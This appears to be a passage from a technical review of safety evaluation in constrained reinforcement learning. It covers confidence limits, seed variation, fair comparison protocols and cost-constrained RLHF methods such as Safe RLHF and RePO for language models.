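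*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) builds intervals from the whole distribution of recorded costs, and its upper limit also requires a known maximum cost. With 95 per cent confidence, the recorded share of episodes below any given cost exceeds the true share by at most η = √(ln 20 / (2n)). To compute such a limit, the tester therefore assumes the worst case, in which a fraction η of episodes has the maximum cost.

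For n = 128, η is 10.8 per cent. That is more than the whole 5 per cent tail, so the upper limit on CVaR is the maximum possible cost, regardless of the test results. The limit falls below the maximum only with 600 or more episodes. Even with 60,000 episodes, the calculation assigns the maximum cost to a tenth of the tail. A tester can estimate CVaR at 5 per cent from a few thousand episodes but can rarely guarantee it.

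### Almost-sure claims and proofs

No number of clean episodes can prove that a policy is almost-surely safe, though a single overrun disproves it. After 2,995 clean episodes, the overrun rate could still be nearly 1,000 per million deliveries. After a million, it could still be about three per million.

A tester can look for a refutation more efficiently by starting episodes in difficult situations, such as a crowded ward. An overrun there counts as a refutation if the situation can occur in use. This search oversamples hard cases, so it does not estimate the overrun rate. Finding no overruns also does not prove that none can occur.

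Proving an almost-sure claim requires a model of which outcomes are possible. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, show how such a proof can work for a simulated drone that must stay below a ceiling of 3 metres. It has three parts:

- Near a steady hover there is a small region that a simple controller provably never leaves.
- A backup policy can bring the drone into this region without crossing the ceiling, from every state in a larger set. The software checks this by simulating the backup policy forwards.
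- A final layer replaces each action that the main policy proposes with the nearest action that keeps this return possible.

A drone that starts in the larger set can therefore always return to safety and never crosses the ceiling. The proof holds for any action the main policy's network outputs, so it does not depend on how well training went.

The proof depends on a known, deterministic model of how the drone moves. It also assumes that the constraints are enforced exactly, but the program checks only a finite number of points along the backup path and solves for the nearest action to within a tolerance. The theorem doesn't cover wind, worn motors or a faulty height sensor unless the model includes them. It also doesn't cover anything missing from the definition of safe. For example, this task has no constraint for the ground, so the proof does not rule out the drone flying into it.

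The certificate also applies only to the complete system. When Yun and colleagues switched off the final layer in one trained policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes. Model Predictive Shielding, a competing method, also simulates a safe recovery before it accepts an action, but it left the safe set in 2.2 per cent of episodes in a lane-keeping task. Yun and colleagues think rapid switching between its controllers caused this.

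Checking sampled actions, as in the navigation study of VIA, does not prove that every action is safe, because an unsafe action could lie between the samples. An almost-sure claim about a physical robot needs both a formal proof, which covers every case in its model, and test episodes on the real machine, which can show whether the model is wrong.

### Episodes and seeds

The intervals so far describe one trained policy, but a claim about a learning method also has to cover the policies that other training runs would produce. Suppose ten seeds each yield a policy, which is tested for 1,000 episodes. Nine policies overrun in 0.5 per cent of episodes and the tenth in 12 per cent. The pooled rate is 1.65 per cent, with an upper limit of about 1.9 per cent, so the method seems to satisfy a 2 per cent chance constraint even though one of its ten policies overruns at six times the permitted rate.

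*Certified Safety Curation* reports a mean cost of 20.96 on PointCircle1 over five seeds, against a budget of 25, with 2,000 episodes per seed. Three seeds had means between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two had means of 59.1 and 27.6. These two policies failed in different ways. The worst had a median episode cost of 54, so most of its episodes exceeded the budget. The other had a median of 14, within the budget, but a minority of high-cost episodes raised its mean. The paper notes that a pooled limit describes a policy drawn at random from the five seeds, not any particular policy that someone might deploy.

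Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds on the drone task and on the lane-keeping task, which uses a simple wheeled vehicle (a unicycle). They ran each policy for 1,000 episodes and reported the worst seed's results separately. The table gives the percentage of safe episodes for six of the methods. SAC is Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, and PS2-RL is the method with the proof.

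| Method | Unicycle: all seeds | Unicycle: worst seed | Drone: all seeds | Drone: worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0% | 47.3% | 0% |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0% | 58.6% | 0% |
| CPO | 64.2% | 0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 97.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At least one of CPO's ten policies failed in every test episode on the drone task, so its 70 per cent safety rate does not mean that each policy fails three times in ten. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian had an expected-cost limit of zero on this task, so their unsafe episodes also violate their own standard of safety.

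Treating CPO's 10,000 drone episodes as independent would give an interval of 70.0 ± 0.9 per cent. Yun and colleagues instead calculate an interval across seeds for the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the ten results. This interval runs from 33 to 100 per cent.

The two sources of variation respond to different remedies. If σ_seed is the standard deviation of the true mean cost between seeds and σ_ep that of the cost between episodes of one policy, then the average over S seeds with n episodes each has a variance of

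σ_seed² / S + σ_ep² / (Sn).

With σ_seed = 5, σ_ep = 20, five seeds and 100 episodes each, the standard error is 2.4. Running 10,000 episodes per seed instead lowers it only to 2.2, while ten seeds with 100 episodes each lower it to 1.7. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar structure for policies that face many tasks, where more episodes per task make the result for each task more precise and more tasks reduce the uncertainty about a new one.

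A tester can also count each seed as a pass or a failure and apply the binomial limit to the counts. If all ten of ten seeds produce safe policies, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 26 per cent of training runs produce an unsafe policy. If all five of five seeds do, the limit is 45 per cent. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and, when all 50 succeed, reports a 95 per cent interval of 92.9 to 100 per cent for the success rate of a new seed.

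Researchers disagree about how many seeds a confidence interval for the mean requires. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten because their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, but a narrow interval can still miss the true value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the bootstrap, which resamples the training runs many times. It finds that, for scores combined over many tasks, bootstrap intervals are adequate with ten runs but too narrow with three. *Position* (2024) finds that these intervals fail so often with few seeds that a trustworthy comparison needs at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also defaults to the bootstrap, but uses Student's t, which can give tighter intervals, when the data fit its assumptions.

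The higher numbers are more realistic for safety. If one training run in ten goes badly wrong, five seeds will include no bad run 59 per cent of the time, and neither method can then account for bad runs. A researcher who uses few seeds should publish the result of every seed, or at least the worst.

Someone deploying a single policy needs only that policy's test results, but must choose the policy before the final test. Suppose ten policies each overrun in 2 per cent of episodes, and each is tested for 100 episodes. There is a 76 per cent chance that at least one policy will have no overruns in its test. The tester should therefore run the chosen policy through new episodes and discard the results used to select it.

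### Safety during training

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) examines several measures of safety during and after training, each of which provides different information.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Episode cost curve | Mean episode cost at each stage of training | When the violations happened |
| Cost rate | Total training cost divided by total training steps | How much harm training caused overall |
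| CVaR | Mean cost of the worst episodes, here the worst half in tests of the final policy | How bad the tail is |
| EMCC | Longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode | Whether violations were brief or prolonged |

The researchers propose their own measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest stretch of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and, for each third of training, average the highest tenth of these values.

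Five methods were tested with three seeds on Circle2D, where an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circular unsafe region. Episodes last up to 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. The table gives results for three of the methods at the hardest level.

| Method | EMCC in each third of training | Cost rate | Final mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
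| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, about 110,000 unsafe steps each in a million training steps, but WCSAC's unsafe steps came in much longer stretches. The batch sizes make this difference more convincing, because CPO's batches held ten episodes and WCSAC's held only one, and the highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value. Yet WCSAC's final policy was safe, while CPO's exceeded the limit.

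Lagrangian TRPO had the lowest EMCC of the three but the worst final policy. It had learned to drive straight through the unsafe region on a short route that takes about 9 of the 50 steps. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A low, steady EMCC with a cost that stays above the limit means the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

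Episodes that end early can also distort safety measures. In a hopping task, Lagrangian TRPO had a lower episode cost early in training than SAC-LB, a method with a barrier penalty, partly because its robot fell sooner. Lagrangian TRPO's EMCC was higher, 0.85 against 0.76, because EMCC divides by episode length. But this division can also give a lower score to an episode with more unsafe steps. Five unsafe steps in a ten-step episode score 0.5, while 100 in a row in a 1,000-step episode score only 0.1. If each unsafe step damages the machine, the total cost matters more.

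The binomial limits for a finished policy do not apply to training episodes, because the policy keeps changing and each version depends on what happened before. Whole training runs are the independent units, so a tester can record the total cost and the number of overruns for each seed and calculate intervals across seeds. If a method is claimed to be almost surely safe throughout training, one overrun in any seed refutes the claim.

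## Running a fair comparison

Someone comparing safe reinforcement learning methods may want to know which one to deploy, which algorithm best solves the problem it was designed for, or how much reward an agent loses under a stricter definition of safe. Each question needs a different experiment, so they have to choose a question before training anything.

| Question | Held fixed | Allowed to vary |
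|---|---|---|
| Which method best meets one deployment requirement? | The requirement and the way of measuring it | The method and its internal budget |
| Which algorithm best solves its own problem? | The definition of safe and the budget | The algorithm |
| What does a stricter definition cost? | The algorithm, its inputs and its tuning | The definition of safe |

### Comparing methods under one requirement

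To choose a method for deployment, the tester writes down one requirement and tests every method against it, whatever definition of safe the method optimizes. The requirement has to specify the cost signal, the budget, the statistic, the episode length and the starting states. For example, it could say that at most 5 per cent of 1,000-step episodes may have an undiscounted cost above 25.

The method's internal budget then becomes a setting to tune, like a learning rate. The experiment has four steps.

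1. Train each method with several internal budgets.
2. Run validation episodes and keep, for each method, the budget that earns the most reward while meeting the requirement.
3. Train the method again at that budget with new seeds.
4. Test the new policies on fresh episodes, and compare the rewards of the methods that still meet the requirement.

Retraining and fresh episodes keep lucky validation results out of the final comparison.

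Suppose an expected-cost method and an almost-sure method give the following results.

| Method | Internal budget | Episodes above 25 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25 | 40% | 20 |
| Expected cost | 15 | 12% | 17 |
| Expected cost | 10 | 4% | 14 |
| Almost-sure | 25 | 1% | 12 |
| Almost-sure | 35 | 5% | 15 |

With both internal budgets at 25, the expected-cost method leads by 20 to 12. But it breaks the 5 per cent requirement by a wide margin, while the almost-sure method leaves most of the allowance unused. At an overrun rate of exactly 5 per cent, the almost-sure method earns 15. Interpolating between budgets of 10 and 15 gives the expected-cost method

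14 + (5 − 4) / (12 − 4) × (17 − 14) ≈ 14.4.

The tester can achieve this reward by choosing a policy at random before each episode, using the one trained at budget 10 with probability 7/8 and the one trained at budget 15 with probability 1/8. The overrun rate is then 7/8 × 4 + 1/8 × 12 = 5 per cent. Without mixing, the method has to use budget 10 and earns 14. Interpolation is less reliable for a CVaR requirement, because mixing policies can raise CVaR.

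The almost-sure method's lead of 0.6 is too small to show that it is better. Near the limit, a change of one percentage point in the overrun rate corresponds to about 0.4 units of reward for the expected-cost method and 0.75 for the almost-sure method. With 1,000 test episodes per policy, sampling error in the overrun rates alone gives the lead a standard error of nearly 0.6. The tester can conclude that the two methods perform about equally well under this requirement, a very different result from 20 to 12.

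Tetteh and Fleming ran a small version of this experiment. They required a mean cost of at most 25 in the worst tenth of episodes. They trained two Lagrangian methods with expected-cost targets of 25, 10 and 5, and reported the highest reward among the policies that met the requirement. The table compares these results with those of their own method, OQ-SAC, which penalizes predicted CVaR.

| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Hopper: reward |
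|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 877 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,693 (target 10) | 1,000 (target 5) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No target qualified | 1,319 (target 5) |

In the main comparison, where the Lagrangian methods had a target of 25, only OQ-SAC met the requirement with every seed on both tasks. After retuning, both Lagrangian methods met it on Hopper and earned more reward than OQ-SAC. This reversal is only suggestive, because the retuned methods had one seed each, OQ-SAC's reward on Hopper had a standard deviation of 556 across three seeds, and the reported results came from the same episodes used to choose the targets.

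Sometimes no method qualifies. On the navigation task PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming tested 16 constrained configurations, and none brought the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes below about 130. The right conclusion in that case is that every method failed. Ranking them by reward would favour whichever method put the least weight on safety.

### Comparing algorithms with the same definition

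To find out how well an algorithm solves its own problem, the tester compares it only with algorithms for the same problem. For example, the tester can compare CPO with PPO-Lagrangian on expected cost, and WCSAC with CVaR-CPO on CVaR at the same tail level. The algorithms must also use the same discounting. The tester should not retune the internal budgets here, because meeting the stated limit is part of the task.

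The best possible reward under the limit would be a useful reference, but is usually unknown. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using planning tasks from industry, such as stocking warehouses and scheduling power plants. Most of its test cases involve no randomness, so a standard optimization solver can find the best plan exactly. The paper counts a case as solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm's cost is below 25 and its reward is within 35 per cent of the solver's.

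At least one of the eight algorithms that Ramanujam and colleagues tested achieved this in five cases. None did in the other three, which involved blending materials and scheduling production. The researchers suggest that these problems are hard because a small change in an action can suddenly make a plan infeasible, which makes training unstable. A table that only ranked the algorithms against one another would not show that all of them were far from a good solution on these three problems.

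However, the solver uses a stricter definition of safe than the algorithms do. It allows no constraint violations, while the algorithms may incur a cost of up to 25, so an algorithm could in principle earn more than the "optimal" reward. For an exact reference, the solver would need the same allowance. A linear program can compute this reference for a small CMDP with an expected-cost constraint.

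### Changing only the definition

Measuring the reward lost under a stricter definition of safe requires an algorithm that can enforce several definitions with few other changes. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for this. The policy observes the cost so far, and an episode loses reward only if its total cost C exceeds the budget d. The form of the penalty determines which quantity the policy keeps low. The last two columns show the penalty for two episodes when d = 25.

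| Penalty if C > d | Quantity kept low | C = 26 | C = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λK, with K fixed | Probability of an overrun | λK | λK |
| λ(C − d) | Mean excess over the budget | λ | 35λ |
| λC | Part of the mean cost that comes from overrunning episodes | 26λ | 60λ |

As λ grows without limit, all three approach the almost-sure constraint. For a finite λ, a short argument limits the overruns under the penalty λC. Let R₀ be the best reward with no constraint and R₁ the best reward of a policy that never overruns. That policy pays no penalty, so the best penalized policy scores at least R₁ after penalties. Its reward before penalties is at most R₀, so its mean penalty is at most R₀ − R₁. Each overrun incurs a penalty of more than λd, and therefore

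P(C > d) ≤ (R₀ − R₁) / (λd).

With R₀ = 20, R₁ = 12 and d = 25, a λ of 6.4 guarantees an overrun rate of at most 5 per cent. The actual rate may be much lower, so a tester who wants to use the full 5 per cent allowance has to tune λ.

Jiang and colleagues call a limit on the mean excess a CVaR constraint, but the two differ. If the mean excess is β, setting ν = d in the CVaR formula shows only that CVaR is at most d + β/ε. The delivery robot from earlier, with a budget of d = 5, has a mean excess of 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 55 = 1.5. Its CVaR at ε = 5 per cent is therefore at most 35, and the actual value is 30.

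A toy example from the paper shows how each definition of safe limits reward. An agent with a cost budget of 4 chooses between three routes. Two earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. Under an expected-cost constraint, the agent can take one of the higher-cost routes half the time and earn 5.5 on average. If at most 20 per cent of episodes may exceed the budget, it can earn 4 on average. Under an almost-sure constraint, it can earn only 3.

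Jiang and colleagues also require each route to have a probability of at least 10 per cent, except when they apply the almost-sure method. Under this requirement their penalty method earns a reward of 4, and they call the almost-sure method's reward of 3 too conservative. But the penalty method's policy overruns in 20 per cent of episodes, while the almost-sure method's policy never does. The almost-sure method therefore earns less because it meets a stricter requirement, not because of a weakness in the method.

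The example also shows that sweeping the penalty weight λ may not be enough to find the best reward under an expected-cost constraint. The agent takes the costly routes as often as it can when λ is below 1, and as rarely as it can when λ is above 1. With the 10 per cent minimum, the mean cost drops from 4.8 to 3.4 as λ passes 1, and no λ above or below 1 produces the policy with a mean cost of exactly 4. A tester may therefore have to mix policies.

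In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of their method, Safe SAC and Safe DQN, with other algorithms over five runs:

- **Expected cost, grid with pits.** Both versions met the limit of 2 after 1,000 episodes with similar rewards. Two competing constrained methods exceeded it.
- **Expected cost, robot navigation.** On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, with a limit of 15, Safe SAC earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit. CPO earned about as much but broke the limit, while FOCOPS and another method, CUP, met it with less reward.
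- **"CVaR", merging onto a highway.** Safe SAC had slightly more reward and a slightly lower mean cost than WCSAC.

These experiments test whether the method beats its competitors and do not compare the definitions. The researchers did not test the chance constraint because they knew of no existing method to compare theirs with. For the CVaR experiment, they report mean cost instead of CVaR. An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), has three more CVaR comparisons, in which WCSAC's constraint covers the worst 90 per cent of episodes, which is close to an ordinary mean.

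To compare definitions using Safe SAC, a tester would need to remove its action filter and tune λ separately for each definition. Whichever penalty the tester chooses, the filter allows only actions that keep the cost so far plus the predicted future cost within the budget. Safe DQN has no such filter, but it failed on some of the larger tasks. Both versions lower λ only when no recent episode has reached the budget, which suits an almost-sure constraint but is too strict for the other definitions.

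Tetteh and Fleming come closer to a direct comparison of definitions. OQ-SAC predicts 16 quantiles of future cost and penalizes the average of the highest four. In one variant, they penalized the average of all 16, which is the expected cost, and left the other settings unchanged. On Hopper, over three seeds, the variant earned a reward of 1,246, compared with 877 for the original. Its mean cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the original.

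Penalizing the tail therefore did not visibly improve safety on this task. But both versions used the same fixed weight on cost, so the same predictions gave the CVaR version a larger penalty, because it averages only the highest quantiles instead of all of them. Both versions also stayed far below the limit of 25. A better test would lower each version's weight until the worst tenth of episodes had a mean cost of 25, and then compare rewards.

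### Equal observations and equal tuning

The tester should let every policy observe the remaining budget, or run each method with and without it, to avoid mistaking the effect of this information for an effect of the definition of safe. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, two of the three CVaR methods observed the remaining budget, but the expected-cost methods did not.

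The cost and the limit must also mean the same thing in every method's code. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) measured cost per step, but the library that supplied some of their baselines measured it per episode, so they converted the baselines' limits and cost estimates to per-step units before training. They also tested all the methods with the same evaluation seeds. Sharing seeds gives every policy the same starting layouts, so none benefits from an easier set and the tester can compare them layout by layout.

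Running each method with its default settings does not mean the methods are equally well tuned. The navigation study used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, even though it had moved several methods to a different learning algorithm. Some methods are also more sensitive to their settings than others. Ramanujam and colleagues note that CPO needs careful tuning to balance reward and safety.

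More tuning can make a method look better even if it has no real advantage. Suppose a tester runs the same algorithm under two names, with 20 random settings for one and 5 for the other. The name with 20 settings will have the best result 80 per cent of the time. Each method should get the same number of trials, the same training time per trial and the same rule for choosing its best setting. Settings that the inventors tried while developing their own method also count as trials.

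A baseline may also need a different cost signal to do well. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gave its constrained baselines the same environments, rewards, network, optimizer and number of training steps as its own method. It tested them with two cost signals, one that penalized each fall and one that penalized each step outside a safe region. With the cost on falls, the baselines met their budget on the easy HalfCheetah task but exceeded it by up to 19 times on two harder robots. Testing a second signal helps show whether a baseline fails because falls are too rare to learn from.

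### Every method under every criterion

Even when the tester picks the winner by one requirement, they should report the other safety measures, because readers may have different requirements. The next table adds invented values for these measures to the earlier example, with CVaR at ε = 5 per cent.

| Method and internal budget | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes above 25 | CVaR | Highest cost seen |
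|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, 25 | 20 | 24 | 40% | 70 | 95 |
| Expected cost, 15 | 17 | 15 | 12% | 50 | 80 |
| Expected cost, 10 | 14 | 10 | 4% | 38 | 70 |
| Almost-sure, 25 | 12 | 15 | 1% | 24 | 28 |
| Almost-sure, 35 | 15 | 20 | 5% | 32 | 37 |

A reader who needs a mean cost of at most 25 would choose the expected-cost method with a budget of 25. A reader who needs at most 5 per cent of episodes to have a cost above 25 would choose the almost-sure method with a budget of 35, and one who needs a CVaR of at most 25 would choose the same method with a budget of 25. No row suits a reader who cannot accept any overrun.

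Real measurements can disagree just as much. Tetteh and Fleming trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards, using one seed. When they went from 8 hazards to 16, the share of episodes over the budget fell from 66 to 37 per cent, but the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 177 to 397. Either measure alone would give the wrong impression of how safety changed.

A plot of reward against measured risk makes the trade-off easier to read. Each method has one curve, with a point for each internal budget and error bars in both directions. A vertical line marks the requirement, and the method whose curve is highest at that line earns the most reward. Each safety measure needs its own plot, because the curves can cross in different places. The tester should not extend a curve beyond its last point; in the example, there are no data on what the almost-sure method would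 earn at an overrun rate of 12 per cent.

If each method has only one internal budget, the plot shows points instead of curves. Hou and colleagues compared seven methods this way, with one cost limit per task and 175 training runs. They report that no competitor had both more reward and a lower CVaR than their own method, BCPPO, on any of the five tasks. This is a weak result, because it would hold for any method with the most reward or the lowest CVaR, however badly that method did on the other measure. The result on the Push1 task is stronger, because BCPPO had at least as much reward as every competitor and no higher CVaR.

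### How SafeOR-Gym scores methods

Ramanujam and colleagues turn reward and cost into a ranking without choosing one requirement. They first keep the Pareto-efficient algorithms, meaning those for which no other algorithm has both more reward and less cost. They then rescale reward and cost within each environment to run from 0 to 1, and calculate

score = α × reward − (1 − α) × cost

for 101 values of α from 0 to 1. The winner is the algorithm with the highest score for the most values of α.

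Lagrangian TRPO did best overall. It was Pareto-efficient in seven cases and won three. However, it kept its cost within the budget of 25 in only five cases, so at least two of its Pareto-efficient results exceeded the budget. The score ignores the budget, so a policy that exceeds it can still win if its reward is high enough.

The rescaling can also make a serious violation look small when another method's result is extreme. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes favours high-reward methods. Suppose a safe method has a reward of 60 and a cost of 10, and a risky one has a reward of 100 and a cost of 100, four times the budget. With only these two, each wins for half of the weights. If a third method is added with a reward of 101 and a cost of 1,000, the risky method's rescaled cost falls from 1 to 0.09 while its rescaled reward barely changes. It then wins for 88 per cent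 of the weights, although neither of the original methods has become safer or more dangerous.

Dividing cost by the budget instead would prevent this, because the risky method's cost would be 4 times the budget whatever other methods were in the table. The tester would still have to decide how much reward a violation is worth. If the requirement is firm, it is simpler to remove the methods that break it and rank the rest by reward.

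### Two objections

Lowering a method's internal budget does not void its guarantee, because a policy with an expected cost of at most 10 also has an expected cost of at most 25. Raising the budget does weaken the guarantee. An almost-sure method with a budget of 35 guarantees, at best, that no episode will cost more than 35, which does not limit how many episodes will cost more than 25.

Whether this matters depends on the requirement. If no episode's cost may exceed 25, the tester should make that the requirement and give the almost-sure method budgets of at most 25. If up to 5 per cent of episodes may exceed 25, an almost-sure guarantee is unnecessary, and fresh test episodes can provide evidence that a method meets the requirement. In the example, the almost-sure method still overran in 1 per cent of episodes with a budget of 25, so training had not delivered the guarantee.

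The other objection is that sweeping budgets takes too much computing. Six methods on eight tasks with ten seeds need 480 training runs at one budget and 2,400 at five. A smaller plan uses three seeds at each of four budgets to find a suitable one, then ten new seeds at that budget. This takes 1,056 runs, about twice as many as a comparison with no tuning. Faster simulators also help. Tomilin and colleagues report training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors, and they used the speed to test different cost limits and tune each method's settings.

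If the sweep still takes too much compute, the tester can use fewer tasks. With only one budget per method, the experiment can show whether each method meets its own requirement, but not which of two methods with different definitions gives more reward for the same risk.

### A reporting template

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) shows how to state clearly what a result covers. It trains its method with information about the safety of individual states, but evaluates every method by average episode cost. It says that its results therefore do not measure whether each state was safe.

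*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that its limit applies to expected cost and does not guarantee that every episode stays within the budget. Its theorem guarantees that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy used during training meets this limit, but its experiments only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of episodes.

The template below covers the same points and the other choices in the protocol. The entries describe an invented experiment.

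| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which method earns the most reward under one requirement? |
| Requirement | At most 5 per cent of episodes have an undiscounted cost above 25 |
| Cost and episodes | 1 for each step of contact; 1,000 steps; a new random layout each time |
| What each method enforces | Method 1: mean discounted cost, averaged over stored states. Method 2: a penalty once the undiscounted cost exceeds the internal budget |
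| Guarantees | None for the 5 per cent limit |
| Observations | Every policy sees the remaining budget |
| Tuning | 20 trials per method, including internal budgets; highest reward among settings that met the requirement in validation |
| Final test | 10 new seeds per method; 1,000 fresh episodes per seed; the same layouts for all methods |
| Safety results | Mean cost, overrun rate, CVaR with its tail level and highest cost, with intervals and a separate row for each seed |
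| Reward results | Reward for each method that passed; methods that failed listed separately |
| Safety during training | Total cost and number of overruns for each seed |
| Available data | Code, settings for all trials, and the cost and reward of every test episode |

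## Average and per-answer safety in language model training

Safe reinforcement learning can also train a language model. The model is the policy, and it chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on the prompt and the answer so far. One prompt with its answer makes up one episode. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly, without drifting too far from its starting point. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict.

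### Safe RLHF limits the mean

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness and made harm a constraint. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a separate cost model.

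The cost model gives each pair of prompt x and answer y a score C(x, y). Training treats σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), as the probability that a person finds y₁ more harmful than y₂. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, so the model would fit the rankings equally well if 5 were added to every score. Dai and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes the scores of answers labelled harmful above zero and the scores of other answers below zero.

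"Safe RLHF" first requires that C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y the model could give, where C measures how harmful the answer is. This is an almost-sure constraint. The paper describes this as hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so it limits the mean of C over prompts and answers instead, using a Lagrangian method.

Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers given by Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, as judged by crowdworkers on a set of evaluation prompts. The improvement does not come from the constraint alone, because the researchers also added new adversarial prompts before the second and third rounds. A limit on the mean could also be met with a higher share of harmful answers.

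### What negative costs permit

Suppose a model gives 99 answers with a cost of −1 each and one with a cost of +50. The mean cost is (−99 + 50)/100 = −0.49, so the model meets a mean-cost limit of zero despite one very harmful answer.

A limit on mean cost allows more harmful answers when the harmless ones score lower. Under the cost model's formula, a cost of −5 already means a 99.3 per cent probability that a person would call the answer harmless, so lowering it to −10 adds almost no safety. But if the mean limit is zero, lowering the cost of every harmless answer from −5 to −10 raises the maximum number of answers that can cost +50 from 9 in 100 to 16 in 100.

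Some arguments in earlier sections depend on the costs there never being negative. When costs can be negative, a zero limit on the mean no longer forbids all harm, Markov's inequality no longer guarantees that a small mean gives a small overrun rate, and the check on published standard deviations no longer works. The ordering of the definitions still holds, because its proofs don't use the sign of the cost. In the example, the CVaR at ε = 5 per cent is (50 − 4)/5 = 9.2, so the model violates a CVaR limit of zero.

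Replacing each cost with max(C, 0) prevents harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones. The example then has a mean cost of 0.5 and fails the constraint. Since the new cost is never negative, a zero limit on its mean again rules out every answer that the cost model scores above zero.

### A limit on every answer

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this replacement in its method, RePO. It requires C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer and calls the offsetting of harm "safety compensation". RePO splits each training batch into answers with a cost of at most zero, which it scores only on helpfulness, and the rest, which also incur a penalty of λ times their cost. The weight λ grows with the mean of max(C, 0) and never falls, but it has a maximum, so enough helpfulness can still outweigh the penalty.

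In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose mean cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on mean cost did not make the model safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which learns directly from preference data and, like Safe RLHF, aims to keep the average cost under a limit. They trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of prompts and labelled answers. The first two columns of results come from the same cost model that scored answers during RePO's training.

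| Base model | Method | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
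| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The table reports mean cost, the criterion used by the rival methods, as well as the new per-answer criterion. Safe RLHF meets a mean limit of zero on both models, but SACPO exceeds it on Llama3.2-3B. RePO exceeds its own stricter limit, which applies to every answer, on both models. The cost is above zero for 4 per cent of its answers on one model and 9 per cent on the other.

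RePO also received higher helpfulness scores from the reward model than Safe RLHF did, on both models. A stricter definition of safety cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the Safe RLHF models must have fallen short of the best policy their own limit allowed. The comparison therefore reflects both the definition of safety and the quality of the training.

### An almost-sure limit during generation

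*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which controls how a language model generates text without changing the model. It adapts the state augmentation of Sauté RL. Each answer starts with a budget of 10, and each token's safety cost is subtracted from it. The program generates many 32-token continuations, scores them by helpfulness, heavily penalizes any that have used up the budget, and extends the best quarter. If every continuation fails, it tries again with different tokens. An optional critic, a small network, predicts whether an unfinished answer will end within the budget.

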